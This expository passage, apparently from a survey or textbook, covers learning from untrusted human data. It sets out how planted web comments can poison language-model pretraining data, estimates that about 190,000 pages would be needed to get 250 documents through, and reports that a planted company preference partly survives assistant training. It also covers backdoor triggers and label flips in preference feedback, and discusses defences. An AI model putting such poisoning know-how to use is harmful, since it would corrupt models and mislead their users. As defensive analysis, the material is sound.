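It is especially hard to identify who contributed a piece of web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would enter training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages rather than posting them, then ran the pages through the steps developers use to prepare text.

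| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction of the text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting to about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final collection, which is feasible with automation. The estimated rate comes from one set of filters and may be too high, because many sites have spam protections that can't be seen in a saved copy.

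Later training can remove most of the effect of planted text. Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favored one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the training text, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points. After ordinary training as an assistant, 2.6 points of that increase remained.

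A cap on each website would not stop such an attacker, who can spread comments over thousands of sites run by honest people. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, and that sites require logins and limit how fast people can post. Dropping all comments would be simpler but would also remove what many honest commenters wrote.

### Honest people who act differently

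Suppose 5 percent of drivers have hand controls instead of pedals and brake earlier than everyone else. A method that discards the 10 percent of recordings least like the rest would remove all of their recordings and an equal number from other drivers. If the resulting policy is useless to drivers with hand controls but perfect for everyone else, its regret, the usual measure, is still small, at most 0.05R.

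A learner that uses only the recordings cannot distinguish an honest minority from attackers who submit identical behavior. If five percent of contributors brake early, they might be honest drivers or attackers trying to make the car a nuisance. The learner must treat both groups the same way, so it either learns from the attackers or ignores the honest drivers.

Limiting the influence of extreme examples has a similar drawback. Halder and colleagues analyze a model in which a few rare examples carry much of the information. The learner reduces every value above a threshold τ to τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence.

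Suppose a clean value exceeds u with probability u^(−q). Ignoring constants, a threshold τ then distorts the average of the clean data by τ^(−(q−1)), and a poisoned share ε can shift it by ετ. These two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/q), and the share of clean examples above that threshold is exactly ε. In this model, a learner with the best possible protection against 1 percent poison therefore also cuts down the most extreme 1 percent of its clean data.

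Some honest minorities are also easier to impersonate. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker may more easily supply a large share of the available text in a language that few people write online. Filters may also remove genuine text in that language, making it easier for planted text to outnumber what is left.

Additional information can separate the groups when behavior alone is not enough. If the data records that a car has hand controls, the learner can compare its driver with others who use them, among whom the early braking is normal. Engineers can also ask contributors why they acted as they did, or include people from the minority in the trusted set. A trusted set drawn only from typical drivers would make the problem worse, because the learner would have more reason to treat the unusual recordings as foreign.

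### Preference labels with a limited number of flips

Preference labels are usually a choice between two options, so the worst an attacker can do to a single label is reverse it. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that acts for K rounds and receives one comparison per round. The adversary sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them in total. The learner is judged on the average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the total regret is at most of order

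(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ measures how strongly labels respond to differences in reward. The first term comes from ordinary randomness in the labels and the second from the flips.

When α = 1, the second term is larger once C exceeds √K. That threshold is 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent, and 1,000 flips in a million rounds, or 0.1 percent. Randomness matters less with more data, so a smaller share of flips can become the main source of error. If C stays fixed as K grows, however, the regret per round still goes to zero, so the flips do no lasting damage to the average, unlike the fixed number of documents that planted a backdoor.

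The method limits how much any one label can change the estimated reward. Labels about behavior for which the learner has little data have the most influence, so the method gives them less weight. It then widens its range of plausible rewards to allow for C flipped labels. Labels about rare behavior are also the most likely to come from unusual situations, so the learner learns more slowly from them even when they are uncorrupted.

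In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, the method had about half the regret of a version that allowed for flips but weighted all labels equally. A method that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had even lower regret. But at 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards failed to include the true reward throughout training in every trial, so its uncertainty estimates were wrong even though it performed well on this small task.

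The learner needs an upper limit on C, which can't be determined from the labels. Capping the number of pairs each person may label can provide one. If the cap is ten pairs and at most 30 people are malicious, C is at most 300. The analysis also assumes that everyone judges by the same reward. The learner can't distinguish someone who honestly prefers the other option from an attacker who flipped the label, so protecting against flips can also erase minority preferences.

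### Contributors who have something to gain

Some people exaggerate their input because the result affects them, and averaging rewards this. Suppose five neighbors, none of whom is trying to break a delivery robot, say how fast it should travel on their street. They want 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 kilometers per hour. If the robot uses the average, it travels at 5, but the person who wants 7 can get it by asking for 17.

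If a speed is set to the median of five people's requests, no one gains by exaggerating. When the median is 5, a person who wants 7 can request any speed above 5 without changing it, and requesting less than 5 can only lower it. This argument works for a single number when everyone prefers speeds closer to their own ideal. Three of the five could still control the median by agreeing on a false answer, and the argument does not automatically extend to a policy with many connected decisions.

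Shading can also be so common that contamination is the wrong model for it. If warehouse workers know that their recorded pace will later become their target, they may all work 10 percent more slowly while the cameras are on. Every recording is then wrong, so the guarantees that require a clean majority do not apply, and the median is also 10 percent too slow. But the error is no more than 10 percent, because nobody slows down by more than that.

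A limit on how far each person departs from honest behavior is more useful here than a limit on how many people do so. The warehouse could also remove people's reason to depart from honest behavior by promising not to use the recordings to set targets. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would be a poor solution because it would give honest people with unusual habits a reason to hide them.

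### Modeling mistakes or assuming the worst

A roughly correct model of people's mistakes makes better use of the data. In the earlier fork example, the coin-flip model gave a single estimate of 70 percent, while assuming arbitrary contamination left a range from 64 to 76 percent. A model can also handle errors that almost everybody makes. If all drivers brake too late in fog, a method for detecting a bad minority will miss this error, but a model of how fog affects people could correct for it.

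Assuming worst-case errors makes sense when nobody knows what the errors will look like. Skalse and Abate found that very mild departures from an assumed model can cause large errors in an inferred reward, and an attacker can look for those departures. Engineers can check a noise model against past mistakes, but not against the behavior of a future attacker. The worst-case approach still needs an upper limit on how much of the data is corrupted. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the learner may discard honest behavior for no benefit.

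A noise model is usually the better choice when the demonstrators are a known group who gain nothing by misleading the learner, especially for long tasks in which most recordings contain a mistake. If anyone can add to the collection and someone might want to harm its users, it is safer to allow for arbitrary data from some contributors.

Engineers can also combine a noise model with a robust method. Suppose 1,000 people each record ten drives of 50 steps, honest drivers slip at 2 percent of steps, and 30 people are malicious. About 64 percent of the honest drives contain an error, so a method that treats every imperfect drive as arbitrary cannot work. But the noise model can handle the slips within each person's 500 steps, while the robust method guards against the 3 percent of people whose data may be anything. This requires enough overlap between the situations that different people face.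 It also leaves the learner open to a trigger that appears only in the malicious recordings, since no honest contributor has shown how to respond to it.
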